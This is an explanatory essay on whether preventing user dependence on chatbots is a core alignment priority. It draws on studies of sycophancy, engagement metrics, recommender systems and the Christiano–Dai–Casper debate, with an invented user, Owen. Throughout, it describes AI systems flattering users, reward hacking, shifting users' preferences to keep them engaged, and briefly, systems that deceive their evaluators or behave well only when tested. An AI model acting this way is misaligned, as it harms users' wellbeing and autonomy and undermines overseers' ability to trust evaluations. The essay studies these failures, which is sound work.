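# Whether preventing user dependence on chatbots should be a core priority of AI alignment

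## What user dependence is, and the two questions about it

User dependence on a chatbot is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces their relationships, judgement or ability to function. Heavy use alone does not qualify. Researchers disagree about who should prevent dependence. Some consider it a job for AI alignment, defined here provisionally as the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value, while others assign it to product designers, courts and regulators. Part of their disagreement is about what alignment covers, so this provisional definition does not settle the question.

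Owen, an invented user, is 27 and talks to a chatbot for three hours every night. Last spring he still met his friends on Thursdays, but by autumn he had stopped seeing them. He may well have a problem, as most people would say, but these facts fit several quite different situations, and the remedy for one would be useless or insulting in another.

### What Owen's three hours could be

A person might use a chatbot a lot without being dependent on it. If he is writing a novel with its help, his friends have moved away, and he could stop using it next week without much trouble, then he is only a heavy user.

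Or he might rely on it for practical tasks such as planning, drafting, looking things up and making decisions. Most practical reliance is harmless, as it is with a calculator. It becomes user dependence when it displaces his own judgement and he cannot easily stop. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they felt dependent. Those 74 typically used a chatbot several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not reliably differ between the groups. The dependent users mostly described relying on chatbots for work and study. One could not begin a project without consulting the chatbot, and a programmer felt their own skills fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship.

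Oddly, the same 74 people on average disagreed with the statements on existing scales of AI dependence. The scales may miss practical dependence because their designers based them largely on clinical ideas, or young adults may use the word "dependent" loosely. The questionnaire results don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that Owen's long evenings are a weaker warning sign than a habit of consulting the chatbot before every small decision would be.

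A third possibility is attachment. Owen has given the chatbot a name, looks forward to talking to it and would miss it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not treat attachment as a problem in itself, because a person can be fond of a chatbot without losing wellbeing or autonomy. Under the classification rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, personal disclosure alone is not enough to infer attachment, however painful the subject. Owen may tell the chatbot about his father's death only because he wants to tell someone. The rules classify reliance for tasks separately.

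Emotional dependence is the form of user dependence in which the chatbot has become a main source of comfort or company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it as involving "intense emotional need and craving", an unhealthy pattern of submission, and mental patterns such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Owen's empty Thursdays are not enough to meet this demanding standard. We would also want to know whether he craves the conversation when his phone is dead, gives way to whatever the chatbot suggests, and tells himself that he could go back to his friends any time he liked.

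It is hard to say where ordinary comfort ends and dependence begins. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the line is fairly clear for a tool that helps people make decisions, because a person relies on it too much when they accept its wrong answers. Comfort has no wrong answer to check, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many. They therefore use "emotional overreliance" to mean reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy, rather than reliance above a certain amount. They also distinguish how a person relies on a chatbot from any harm that results.

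Those qualities are hard to observe. Nguyen and colleagues annotated 114 conversation histories from users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found people treating the chatbot as a genuine companion in 58, saying they had no need to talk to anyone else in five, and returning compulsively in one. Annotators also agreed least about compulsive return. None of the language models the team tested as detectors picked up either of the two rare behaviours, which is not surprising with so few examples. Still, someone reading Owen's transcripts would notice his affection for the chatbot long before noticing that he cannot stop using it.

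The word addiction emphasises compulsion, which need not involve affection. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes escapist role-play, pseudo-social companionship and the "epistemic rabbit hole", in which people compulsively ask a chatbot open-ended questions until their responsibilities and wellbeing suffer. Owen could be addicted in this last sense while spending every evening asking about the history of Roman roads. But the term addiction comes from clinical work on drugs and gambling, and Milton and colleagues caution that applying symptoms of substance use disorder to chatbot use risks making ordinary habits look like illness.

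Owen may have stopped seeing his friends because of the chatbot, or he may have taken up the chatbot because he had already withdrawn. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, so the second explanation is a serious possibility in any real case. But suppose Owen's is the worse case, in which the chatbot led him to withdraw. He turned down his friends' invitations to be home by nine, he has twice tried and failed to cut back, and the chatbot is now most of his company. That is emotional dependence, and one can ask what in the making of the chatbot might have encouraged it.

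### How training and metrics can reward dependence

Part of the answer lies in training on human feedback, which adjusts a model so that it produces the answers people rate highly or prefer. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. A developer starts with a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any passage.
2. People known as raters look at two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
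3. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer a rater would pick, and expresses the prediction as a score.
4. Further training changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the choices directly. Either way, the training data consists of judgements made on the spot. This works for many tasks, because a rater can see at once whether an explanation is clear or a piece of code runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it works badly for personal matters, because the answer a person wants during the conversation often differs from the one that serves them over the following months.

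Suppose Owen tells a chatbot that a friend has cancelled on him again and that he feels like giving up on the whole group. The chatbot could agree that he deserves better and offer to keep him company, or it could suggest that the friend may have had a reason and that Owen ring him tomorrow. If raters slightly prefer the first kind of answer across thousands of similar comparisons, training will make such answers more common. This can happen without any employee deciding that Owen should lose his friends, and nobody asks the raters three months later how things turned out.

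The first answer is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Experimental evidence suggests that people reward it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's conduct as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. Participants rated the quality of the agreeable version's responses 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. A later version of the study, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments and 2,405 people, and also reports that 11 leading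 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

So flattery can increase both ratings and return visits. But the live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to find fault, and a tactful, honest chatbot might have done much better against the flattering one. Participants also stated only an intention, after one conversation, so the experiment did not measure dependence, which takes weeks or months to form.

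Companies also measure engagement, or how much people use a product, through figures such as session length, messages sent and return visits. They do this separately from training, often with different staff and for different purposes. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on building chatbots from cheaper models, is unusually explicit in defining engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. It estimates this from the share of a group who interact with the chatbot within a set window around a given moment. Two versions can then be compared in an A/B test, which gives them to different groups of users. If 300 out of 1,000 people with the new version are active at some point on the twentieth day, and 250 out of 1,000 with the old one, the engagement ratio is 1.2 and the new version looks better.

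The paper's justification is that good conversations keep people longer. They often do, and a chatbot that nobody returns to is probably not much use. But Owen's three hours raise the ratio whether or not they help him. If he recovers and goes back to his Thursdays, the ratio falls, and a manager who looks only at the chart will mistake his recovery for the loss of a customer.

Engagement can shape a chatbot's behaviour in two ways. A company can test different versions and keep the one people use more, or it can train the chatbot directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes the second approach. Its reward model learned to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, and it scored replies on that basis, without a human rater. A thirty-day A/B test then tracked conversation length and how many users came back.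 Both papers are old by the field's standards, and neither is evidence of how the large developers train their general assistants in 2026.

Commercial pressure extends beyond any one training method, however. Anderson and colleagues point to usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward continued interaction even where less of it would serve the user better. The pressure depends partly on how a company charges. A company that charges by the message earns more from each extra hour Owen spends chatting in the evening, whereas one that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing in that hour and gains from it only if it makes him more likely to renew.

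Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. A standard example is a cleaning robot that earns points for each piece of rubbish it collects and learns to tip the bin over and start again. Sycophancy can arise in the same way, when a developer wants helpful answers but measures approval, and the model learns to flatter. Anderson and colleagues trace the difficulty to timing. Approval arrives with every message, while signs that a person's life is going better arrive late, if at all, and are hard to attribute to any one reply, so training optimizes for approval.

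The company's aim determines whether Owen's dependence counts as reward hacking. If the company used ratings as a stand-in for helping him, then a chatbot that keeps him from his friends has earned high ratings without helping him, which is reward hacking. If the company wanted long sessions, then the chatbot did what it was trained to do, and this isn't reward hacking, even though Owen spends his evenings the same way.

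### Whether it belongs to alignment, and whether it comes first

The debate conflates two questions. The first is whether preventing user dependence falls within the scope of alignment at all. The second is whether it should be a core priority, meaning that it would get an ongoing share of researchers, computing power and testing time, and perhaps be grounds for delaying a release, even if that left less for other alignment work.

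The two questions depend on different facts. The question of scope depends on how the behaviour comes about and whose intentions a system has to serve. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines alignment in terms of human intentions, values or norms, which may be the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's. In Owen's case, these intentions conflict. The company may want him to stay, and at half past eleven he wants to stay too, but on Sunday morning he wishes he had gone out. A chatbot could be aligned with what the company and Owen wanted at the time, yet badly misaligned with what he wished the next morning.

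Opinion also seems divided on how the behaviour comes about. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, reports an exercise at a 2025 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, in which thirteen researchers sorted the features that foster emotional reliance into deliberate design and by-product. They placed most visible behaviour, such as instant replies and an even temper, under deliberate design, and most technical methods, including training on human feedback, under by-product. They placed engagement maximisation near the boundary. Thirteen people's impressions do not establish what companies intend, but they show why the scope question is hard, since the same chatbot has both deliberately designed features and tendencies that nobody chose.

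Priority is a separate question that depends on how bad the harm is, how many people suffer it, whether someone outside alignment research would deal with it anyway, and whether the work would help with other failures. If twice as many people turned out to be in Owen's position as anyone had thought, that would strengthen the case for putting dependence near the top of the list without changing the case for calling it an alignment problem.

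One can therefore answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A researcher might accept that Owen's chatbot is misaligned, since its makers meant it to help him but it learned in training to please him. She may still want her laboratory to spend the next year on systems that deceive the people testing them. She might reason that a product team can change how the chatbot responds to Owen late at night, that a court can make the company pay if it refuses to make the change, and that Owen can recover, whereas a system that deceives its testers could leave nobody able to correct it.

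Cheong and colleagues come close to this position. They write that emotional reliance "possibly seems to be a softer concern" than bioweapons or misaligned superintelligence, but they still ask for sustained attention to it. They do not present this as a point about what alignment covers.

The opposite answers on scope and urgency are just as coherent. A consumer lawyer may deny that Owen's dependence has anything to do with alignment and still think it is the most pressing harm chatbots cause, one that legislators should deal with this year.

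Anyone who wants dependence to be a core priority of alignment therefore has to show both that it is an alignment problem and that it deserves that priority. Evidence of a faulty training objective helps mainly with the first. Anderson and colleagues attribute the problem to what developers train models to do, and they ask each provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. A developer could accept this diagnosis and offer such a mode without moving dependence ahead of anything else on its alignment agenda.

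## Up to 2022: the dispute over what alignment covers

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment. Under this definition, known as intent alignment, an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. It concerns the system's motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning the employer's real preference would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

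Other researchers wanted the word to cover more, and whether Owen's chatbot counts as misaligned depends on which of them one follows.

### What each definition implies about Owen

Under Christiano's definition, whether the chatbot is aligned depends largely on the company's aim, as with reward hacking. A chatbot that pursues long evenings is aligned if the company wanted them, but misaligned if the company wanted Owen to be better off. The chatbot might also be trying to help Owen and wrongly taking his good mood at midnight as a sign of success, in which case it would be aligned but mistaken, like the assistant with the apples.

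We would have to know what the chatbot is trying to do to tell these cases apart, and Christiano admitted that it was unclear how to apply the idea of a motive to an AI system. He warned against inferring the motive directly from the training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say people are trying to maximise it. Similarly, raters may have rewarded flattery without producing a chatbot that is trying to flatter.

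It also matters whose wants count. In 2018 Christiano wrote of an "operator", who could be Owen, but by 2022 he wrote of a "designer", which suggests the company. If Owen's wants count, we still have to choose between what he wants at half past eleven and what he wishes on Sunday morning. Christiano told his critics that by "want" he meant some idealised version that is hard to define, so Owen's regret on Sunday would probably count. A chatbot that makes its user dependent can therefore count as misaligned under intent alignment, provided the user is the person it is supposed to serve. If it is supposed to serve the designer, Owen's interests matter only as far as the designer cares about them.

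Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected in the replies that the definition excluded problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. He preferred a broader usage that he traced to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In that usage, alignment means all research on how to develop sufficiently advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Dai would include problems that AI makes much worse, and problems that AI did not cause but that some part of its design might best solve.

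Owen's dependence fits Dai's test fairly well, since how a developer trains the chatbot can encourage or discourage it. Dai raised a related worry in a draft he posted in the same discussion. He feared that AI, including AI aligned in Christiano's sense, might offer people options that parts of their motivation could not resist, like stronger versions of video game and social media addiction. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but thought it deserved separate study and a separate name. He also asked whether the broad definition covered making AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions also lead to better outcomes. If it did, he thought, the definition no longer separated alignment from capability and was of little use.

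Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, instead asked what a system should be aligned with. He distinguished six targets, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI system, which leaves out the company. The verdicts on Owen in the table are inferences from Gabriel's definitions.

| Target | What the system does | Verdict on Owen's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Aligned, as long as he asks it to keep talking |
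| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | Misaligned if he has told it he means to cut back and it ignores this |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Aligned, because he comes back every night |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Probably misaligned, if he would choose his friends on seeing how the year went |
| Interests | What is best for him, objectively speaking | Misaligned, because he has lost most of his company |
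| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Depends on whose values, and on how much weight they give to his freedom to choose |

The third row shows the problem most clearly, because a chatbot can satisfy Owen's revealed preferences perfectly by keeping him dependent. Gabriel listed addiction among the reasons people prefer things that harm them. He added that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may learn to want less. Owen could stop missing his Thursdays, and the chatbot would then look even better on this measure.

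Informed preferences avoid some of this, but Owen might understand exactly what he is giving up and still prefer the chatbot. Interests provide the strongest case against his dependence, because Gabriel counted social relationships among the things that make a life go well. But he also counted autonomy, and a chatbot that refuses to talk after nine for Owen's own good would protect his relationships while limiting his autonomy somewhat. Gabriel favoured principles grounded in values, which could combine a person's directions with limits based on their interests. That left open who should choose the principles.

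Wellbeing-inclusive alignment requires a system to also serve the lasting interests of the people it affects, and it draws mainly on the fifth target. Arguments against relying on the earlier targets were already common. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later described an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, such as clicks, are not enough. However, one can accept that clicks are a poor guide to a good life and still think that finding a better guide is a job for people outside alignment research.

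### Recommender systems as the early test case

Before chatbots were popular, people had this argument about recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. These systems already had billions of users, and companies judged them largely by clicks and time spent. They also raised Owen's difficulty in a simpler form, because a person can keep clicking on things and regretting it later.

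Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known argument that such systems could change their users. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he argued that instead of showing people what they already like, a system rewarded for clicks could earn more reward by sending them a chain of content that turned them into people who click more readily. In his BBC Reith Lectures, as quoted in the New Statesman (2021), he said that more predictable people are easier to supply with things they will click on, and that users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable.

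As an invented example, suppose a system will show someone 1,000 items. A varied feed gets clicks on 20% of them, or 200 in total. A feed of angry politics gets clicks on only 10% of the first 300 items, or 30. By then the person has become angrier and clicks on 40% of the remaining 700, or 280, which brings the total to 310. A system that picks each item for its own chance of a click will choose the varied feed, but one that learns to maximise total clicks may choose the angry one.

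So the argument depends on the time horizon used in training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) examines the incentive that long-horizon training creates to shift people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tests the idea on simulated users with a standard Q-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted the users' preferences, though no one had instructed it to. But the simulation was far smaller than a real recommendation problem, and the researchers had designed the simulated users so that their preferences could shift.

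Evidence from real platforms was much thinner. Russell conceded in the World Economic Forum interview that nobody outside the companies knew the answer, because the companies kept the data to themselves. He also conceded that his claim rested on mathematical models. Sceptics doubted that the algorithms of the day could change people reliably enough for this to be worthwhile. They also pointed out that extreme content attracts clicks straight away, so a system with no long-term strategy might show it too. Finding a lot of it in people's feeds would therefore not confirm Russell's account.

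Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. If anything, the recommendations had a moderating effect. When a viewer of partisan videos switched to moderate ones, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos. This is evidence against Russell's claim about political extremes, at least on YouTube, but a recommender could still keep people watching for longer than they would like. By contrast, a study of more than 50,000 Amazon customers, republished in HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI*, found that it had become harder over time for those customers to change their preferences. However, its measurement method biased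 the sample, so the result may not hold for Amazon customers in general.

Russell's argument is therefore better evidence that an incentive exists than that it has affected users. It applies to a chatbot only if the developer trains it, or selects among versions of it, based on what users do over many exchanges. Training on ratings of single answers can produce flattery without any planning across exchanges. More formal work on chatbots that change what their users want followed in 2023 and 2024.

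Russell also saw that users might not object to the change. Someone whose opinions a feed has altered will usually think the new opinions are right, and it is unclear whether a system should then serve the person he was or the person he has become. We can't simply forbid systems to change preferences, because reading a newspaper changes them too. If Owen says next year that he never much liked his friends, we might not be able to tell from his transcripts whether the chatbot helped him discover this or caused it.

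*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) argued for recommender systems that serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that would adjust its suggestions slightly when users told it about long-term goals, such as spending more time with friends. They also proposed a monthly summary of how someone had spent their time, next to a setting for how they would like to spend it.

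*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which companies had modified recommender systems already in use to serve human values. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a workshop on the subject, lists ideas such as clearer user controls and surveys to help select content. By 2022, researchers were already using the word "alignment" for work on products that served people's impulses at the expense of their longer-term wishes. This is a precedent for calling dependence an alignment problem, but it does not show that preventing dependence should be a core priority.

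In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender wrote that he did not know what it meant for a recommender to be aligned, or how to measure it. He said that people ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If they cancelled their subscriptions after getting what they asked for, he could not tell what their true preference was. Another commenter suggested, as a minimal test, asking whether the user is better off because the system exists.

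Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the essay offered little evidence that recommenders were doing serious harm, and in 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note agreeing that the evidence was weak and speculative. They replied that they mainly argued for work on recommenders because they hoped it would help align much more powerful AI. They guessed, with very little confidence in their numbers, that robustly aligning recommenders might solve 1–10% of that larger problem. Shah answered that anyone with that motive should work on the larger problem directly. His reply is persuasive unless recommenders offer something that direct work lacks, and Vendrov and Nixon did suggest that recommenders offer plentiful feedback from real users.

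### Christiano's argument for keeping alignment separate

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a short post that distinguished alignment from the uses companies were making of it. One can set out his argument in six steps:

1. Alignment is a technical problem, namely how to build AI that tries to act as its designer wishes.
2. The most important reason to solve it is that failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Christiano put the total risk at around 10–20%.
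3. Existing systems are already misaligned in the sense that they often do things their designers did not want. ChatGPT made up facts, for example, and often defended them when users challenged it. Researchers can develop and test alignment techniques on such failures.
4. Solving the technical problem would let developers decide whether their systems generate sexual content or comment on politics. Customers could choose among the results, and regulators and legislators could restrict them. Alignment researchers, as such, have no business pushing for any particular decision.
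5. Companies may use alignment techniques to train extremely conservative and inoffensive systems, and people whom those systems frustrate may conclude that alignment means making AI inoffensive.
6. A backlash of that kind could undermine efforts to prevent AI from killing everyone, so people should not confuse alignment with corporate policy.

Christiano was writing about inoffensive systems and did not discuss dependence, so applying his argument to Owen is an inference. His argument fits well if the company chose to maximise session length, because the chatbot would then be doing what its designer wanted, and step 4 would leave the matter to customers and regulators. A similar backlash is also conceivable, since users who resent a chatbot for telling them to go to bed might come to think of alignment as nagging.

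The fit is poor if the company wanted to help Owen but training produced a chatbot that flattered instead. The third step would then group that chatbot with a ChatGPT that makes up facts, because both do what their designers did not want. So even the narrow definition makes some dependence an alignment problem, but outsiders seldom know enough about companies' intentions to tell which cases it includes.

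The fourth step also depends on developers being able to choose. Gabriel had questioned the "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load in any values later. He suspected that the methods used to build AI might limit which values it can take on. If training on immediate approval cannot produce a chatbot that looks after Owen's lasting interests, then a regulator who orders the company to sell one is asking for something nobody knows how to make. Finding out how would be technical work, and Christiano could accept it as alignment without taking a view on whether the company should sell the result. In the discussion of his post, he wrote that people should be able to choose the properties of AI systems rather than leave them to the accidents of training.

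His claim about backlash concerns the consequences of using a word loosely, so it could be correct even if dependence were clearly part of alignment. It was also a prediction, and he offered no evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

Dai replied that a backlash seemed likely only if a few large companies supplied nearly all AI and made it too cautious for many users. He then gave what he saw as the best version of the critics' case, though he was not sure he agreed with it. In that world, people would have good reason to worry about concentrated power, and they might reasonably worry about alignment too, since Christiano had defined it as getting AI to do what its designer wants. They could ask why researchers don't instead work on AI that tries to satisfy humanity's values as a whole.

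Christiano doubted that a technique could serve humanity's values without also being able to serve those of a smaller group. He expected developers to compete, and he thought the main danger of concentrated power came from the falling value of human labour, however many developers there were. He thought people who disliked what AI was doing should oppose those uses or AI development itself. Dai still worried that developers with modest profits could have enormous cultural influence if they all gave their systems the same outlook.

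Dai's objection concerns scope because it is about whose wishes an aligned system should serve. It also reveals a weakness in the fourth step when applied to dependence, since customers can discipline companies only if they can leave. Owen has tried twice to cut back and failed, and if every popular chatbot encourages long evenings of use, switching to another would not help him much. That strengthens the case for regulation at least as much as the case for calling his problem misalignment.

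### Casper's reply, and the question of priority

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, called his response to Christiano "a reply but not an objection". He accepted that a backlash was possible but wanted safety researchers to put much more emphasis on near-term applications, including recommender systems.

The simplest argument was that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, just as health and poverty do. As an argument about priority, it gives people a reason to care about Owen, but it doesn't establish whether an alignment researcher, a psychologist or a court should help him. Casper called such harms "AI safety issues", a wider label than alignment, so Christiano could accept the point without changing his definition. A reader replied that near-term problems still had to be prioritized by their size, tractability and neglect. The reader thought the case was strongest for widely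 used products that companies had little incentive to fix, and gave recommender systems as the obvious example.

Casper also argued that researchers would learn things from near-term work that they could use later. To make recommender systems work well for people, they would have to get much better at distinguishing what people truly want from what they seem to want. The same skill would help a chatbot recognise that Owen's nightly visits are a poor guide to his wishes. This too is mainly an argument about priority, and its strength depends on how much of the skill carries over to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

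His remaining reason was political. He thought safety researchers already had too many critics, and that dismissing near-term work turned potential allies into opponents. He considered it "overwhelmingly clear" that this neglect caused more backlash than the inoffensive systems that worried Christiano, but his only evidence was some negative press and his own recent conversations, which is little support for such a confident claim. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the people building AI saw many near-term campaigners as scolds and that safety researchers would gain influence by keeping their distance from them.

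In a friendly reply, Christiano agreed with what he took to be Casper's most important claims and thought some near-term applications could plausibly be top priorities for people who want to do good. But he wanted others to judge his research, and that of his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, by its actual aims. He particularly disputed the supposed lessons. He said his work dealt almost entirely with very simple aspects of what people want, and that inferring the subtleties of human values was not a significant part of it. He also didn't expect rules against discrimination or autonomous weapons to be much use against catastrophic risk.

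Casper was surprised that methods for detecting faults in advanced AI might not help with today's models, and asked why they would be useless for self-driving cars. Christiano answered that engineers can usually check what happened on the road, whereas his group worried about systems that might permanently fool the people evaluating them, or behave well only while they believed someone was testing them. Casper was not persuaded and struggled to think of a tool that would find dangerous hidden faults but not ordinary ones.

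A chatbot that fosters dependence falls somewhere between the car and the deceptive system. Nobody can check at the time whether a comforting reply was good for Owen, so the problem has some of the difficulty that interested Christiano. But a researcher can ask Owen and his friends a year later, and the chatbot can foster dependence without hiding anything. Work on dependence might therefore help researchers judge answers whose effects appear late, but contribute much less to detecting deliberate deception.

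In 2018, responding to Dai's worry about AI that corrupts people's values, Christiano guessed that work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He said the comparison depended on empirical estimates rather than on any simple argument. He also took back part of his original post, where he had defended the narrow definition partly on the ground that the problems it left out were less urgent. He now wrote that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. By that standard, neither side can settle how important dependence is by deciding whether to call it an alignment problem. They would need to estimate how much harm chatbots do by making users dependent and how far research could reduce that harm, and nobody in the exchange had offered such an estimate by the end of 2022.

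## 2023 and 2024: chatbots that can change what their users want

Developers usually train a chatbot as if its users' preferences were set before the conversation began and never changed, however long they talked. This makes training manageable because developers can learn what people like and then optimise for it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), which introduced the term "social reward hacking", describes the assumption as treating human goals as "stable, predefined and exogenous" (coming from outside the interaction).

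The assumption is harmless when someone asks a chatbot to convert euros into dollars. But Owen talks to his chatbot for three hours a night, and by autumn he may want different things than he did in spring, partly because of it. Russell had made this kind of argument about recommender systems, and in 2024 he and four colleagues at Berkeley extended it to AI systems in general.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) open *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should obey, and even less clear if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her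 worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

### Putting changeable preferences into the mathematics

Researchers commonly model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. The system tries to maximise its total score, and the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

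- the states the world can be in
- the cognitive states the person can be in, which include anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions open to the system
- the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

So an action can change the person, and the changed person may score the same action differently.

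In their simplest example, a system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100. If the system has two steps and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, exposing him twice yields −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone yields 20, so it leaves him alone. With three steps, exposing him each time yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so it exposes him.

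Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous" because no course of action is best according to every person Bob could become. The converted Bob would always want the conspiracy theories that the original Bob would never want.

### Two ways of talking to Owen

The same thing can happen with much less dramatic numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of Owen's chatbot. Owen gives the honest version a score of 0.7 per session and returns after each session with probability 0.8, so the expected number of sessions is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 and the expected total score is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. He gives the flattering version 0.8 per session and returns with probability 0.95, so the expected number of sessions is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 and the expected total is 20 × 0.8 = 16.

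Suppose we could show the transcripts to Owen as he was in spring, before any of this began. He would score the honest replies at 0.7, as he does later. But he would dislike both the flattery and the later Owen who enjoys it, and would score the flattery at −0.1 per session.

| Version | Expected sessions | Total, scored by Owen at the time | Total, scored by Owen as he was in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
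| Honest | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Flattering | 20 | 16 | −2 |

The flattering version scores 12.5 points higher if we judge each stage by the preferences Owen has at the time, but 5.5 points lower if we judge by his preferences in spring. The results differ only because we use different preferences to judge the same chatbot behavior.

Owen's preference for the flattering replies adds only half a point over five sessions. The other 12 of the 12.5 points come from the fifteen extra sessions, so a developer who maximises the total has a far stronger incentive to keep Owen coming back than to please him on any one evening.

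The totals also count an evening away from the chatbot as zero. Suppose the honest version leaves Owen with fifteen free evenings, which he spends with his friends and would score at 0.9 each. Its total becomes 3.5 + 13.5 = 17, which is higher than the flattering version's total even by Owen's scores at the time. But the developer has no ratings for those evenings, so it could never learn this from chat logs alone.

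### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

When a user's preferences can change, anyone training a system has to decide which of those preferences to use when adding up its scores. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of making that choice.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
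| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores any objection the person had before changing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early wishes, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping someone change for the better, and can still reward unwanted influence |
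| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they change | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still lead the person away from that version |
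| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | One dissenting version can rule out everything except doing nothing |

Existing methods often resemble the riskier rows. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Ordinary training on human feedback can resemble final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. These comparisons are loose and rest on simplifying assumptions.

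People's earlier preferences can be wrong too, so relying on what Owen wanted in spring is not always a remedy, though it works with the invented numbers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging them even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

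People go to a tutor or a therapist to be changed, and some will use a chatbot for the same reason. A rule against all influence would block these changes. It would also require the chatbot to leave users' preferences on their natural course, so if Owen was already drifting away from his friends before he opened the app, the chatbot could do little to stop the drift.

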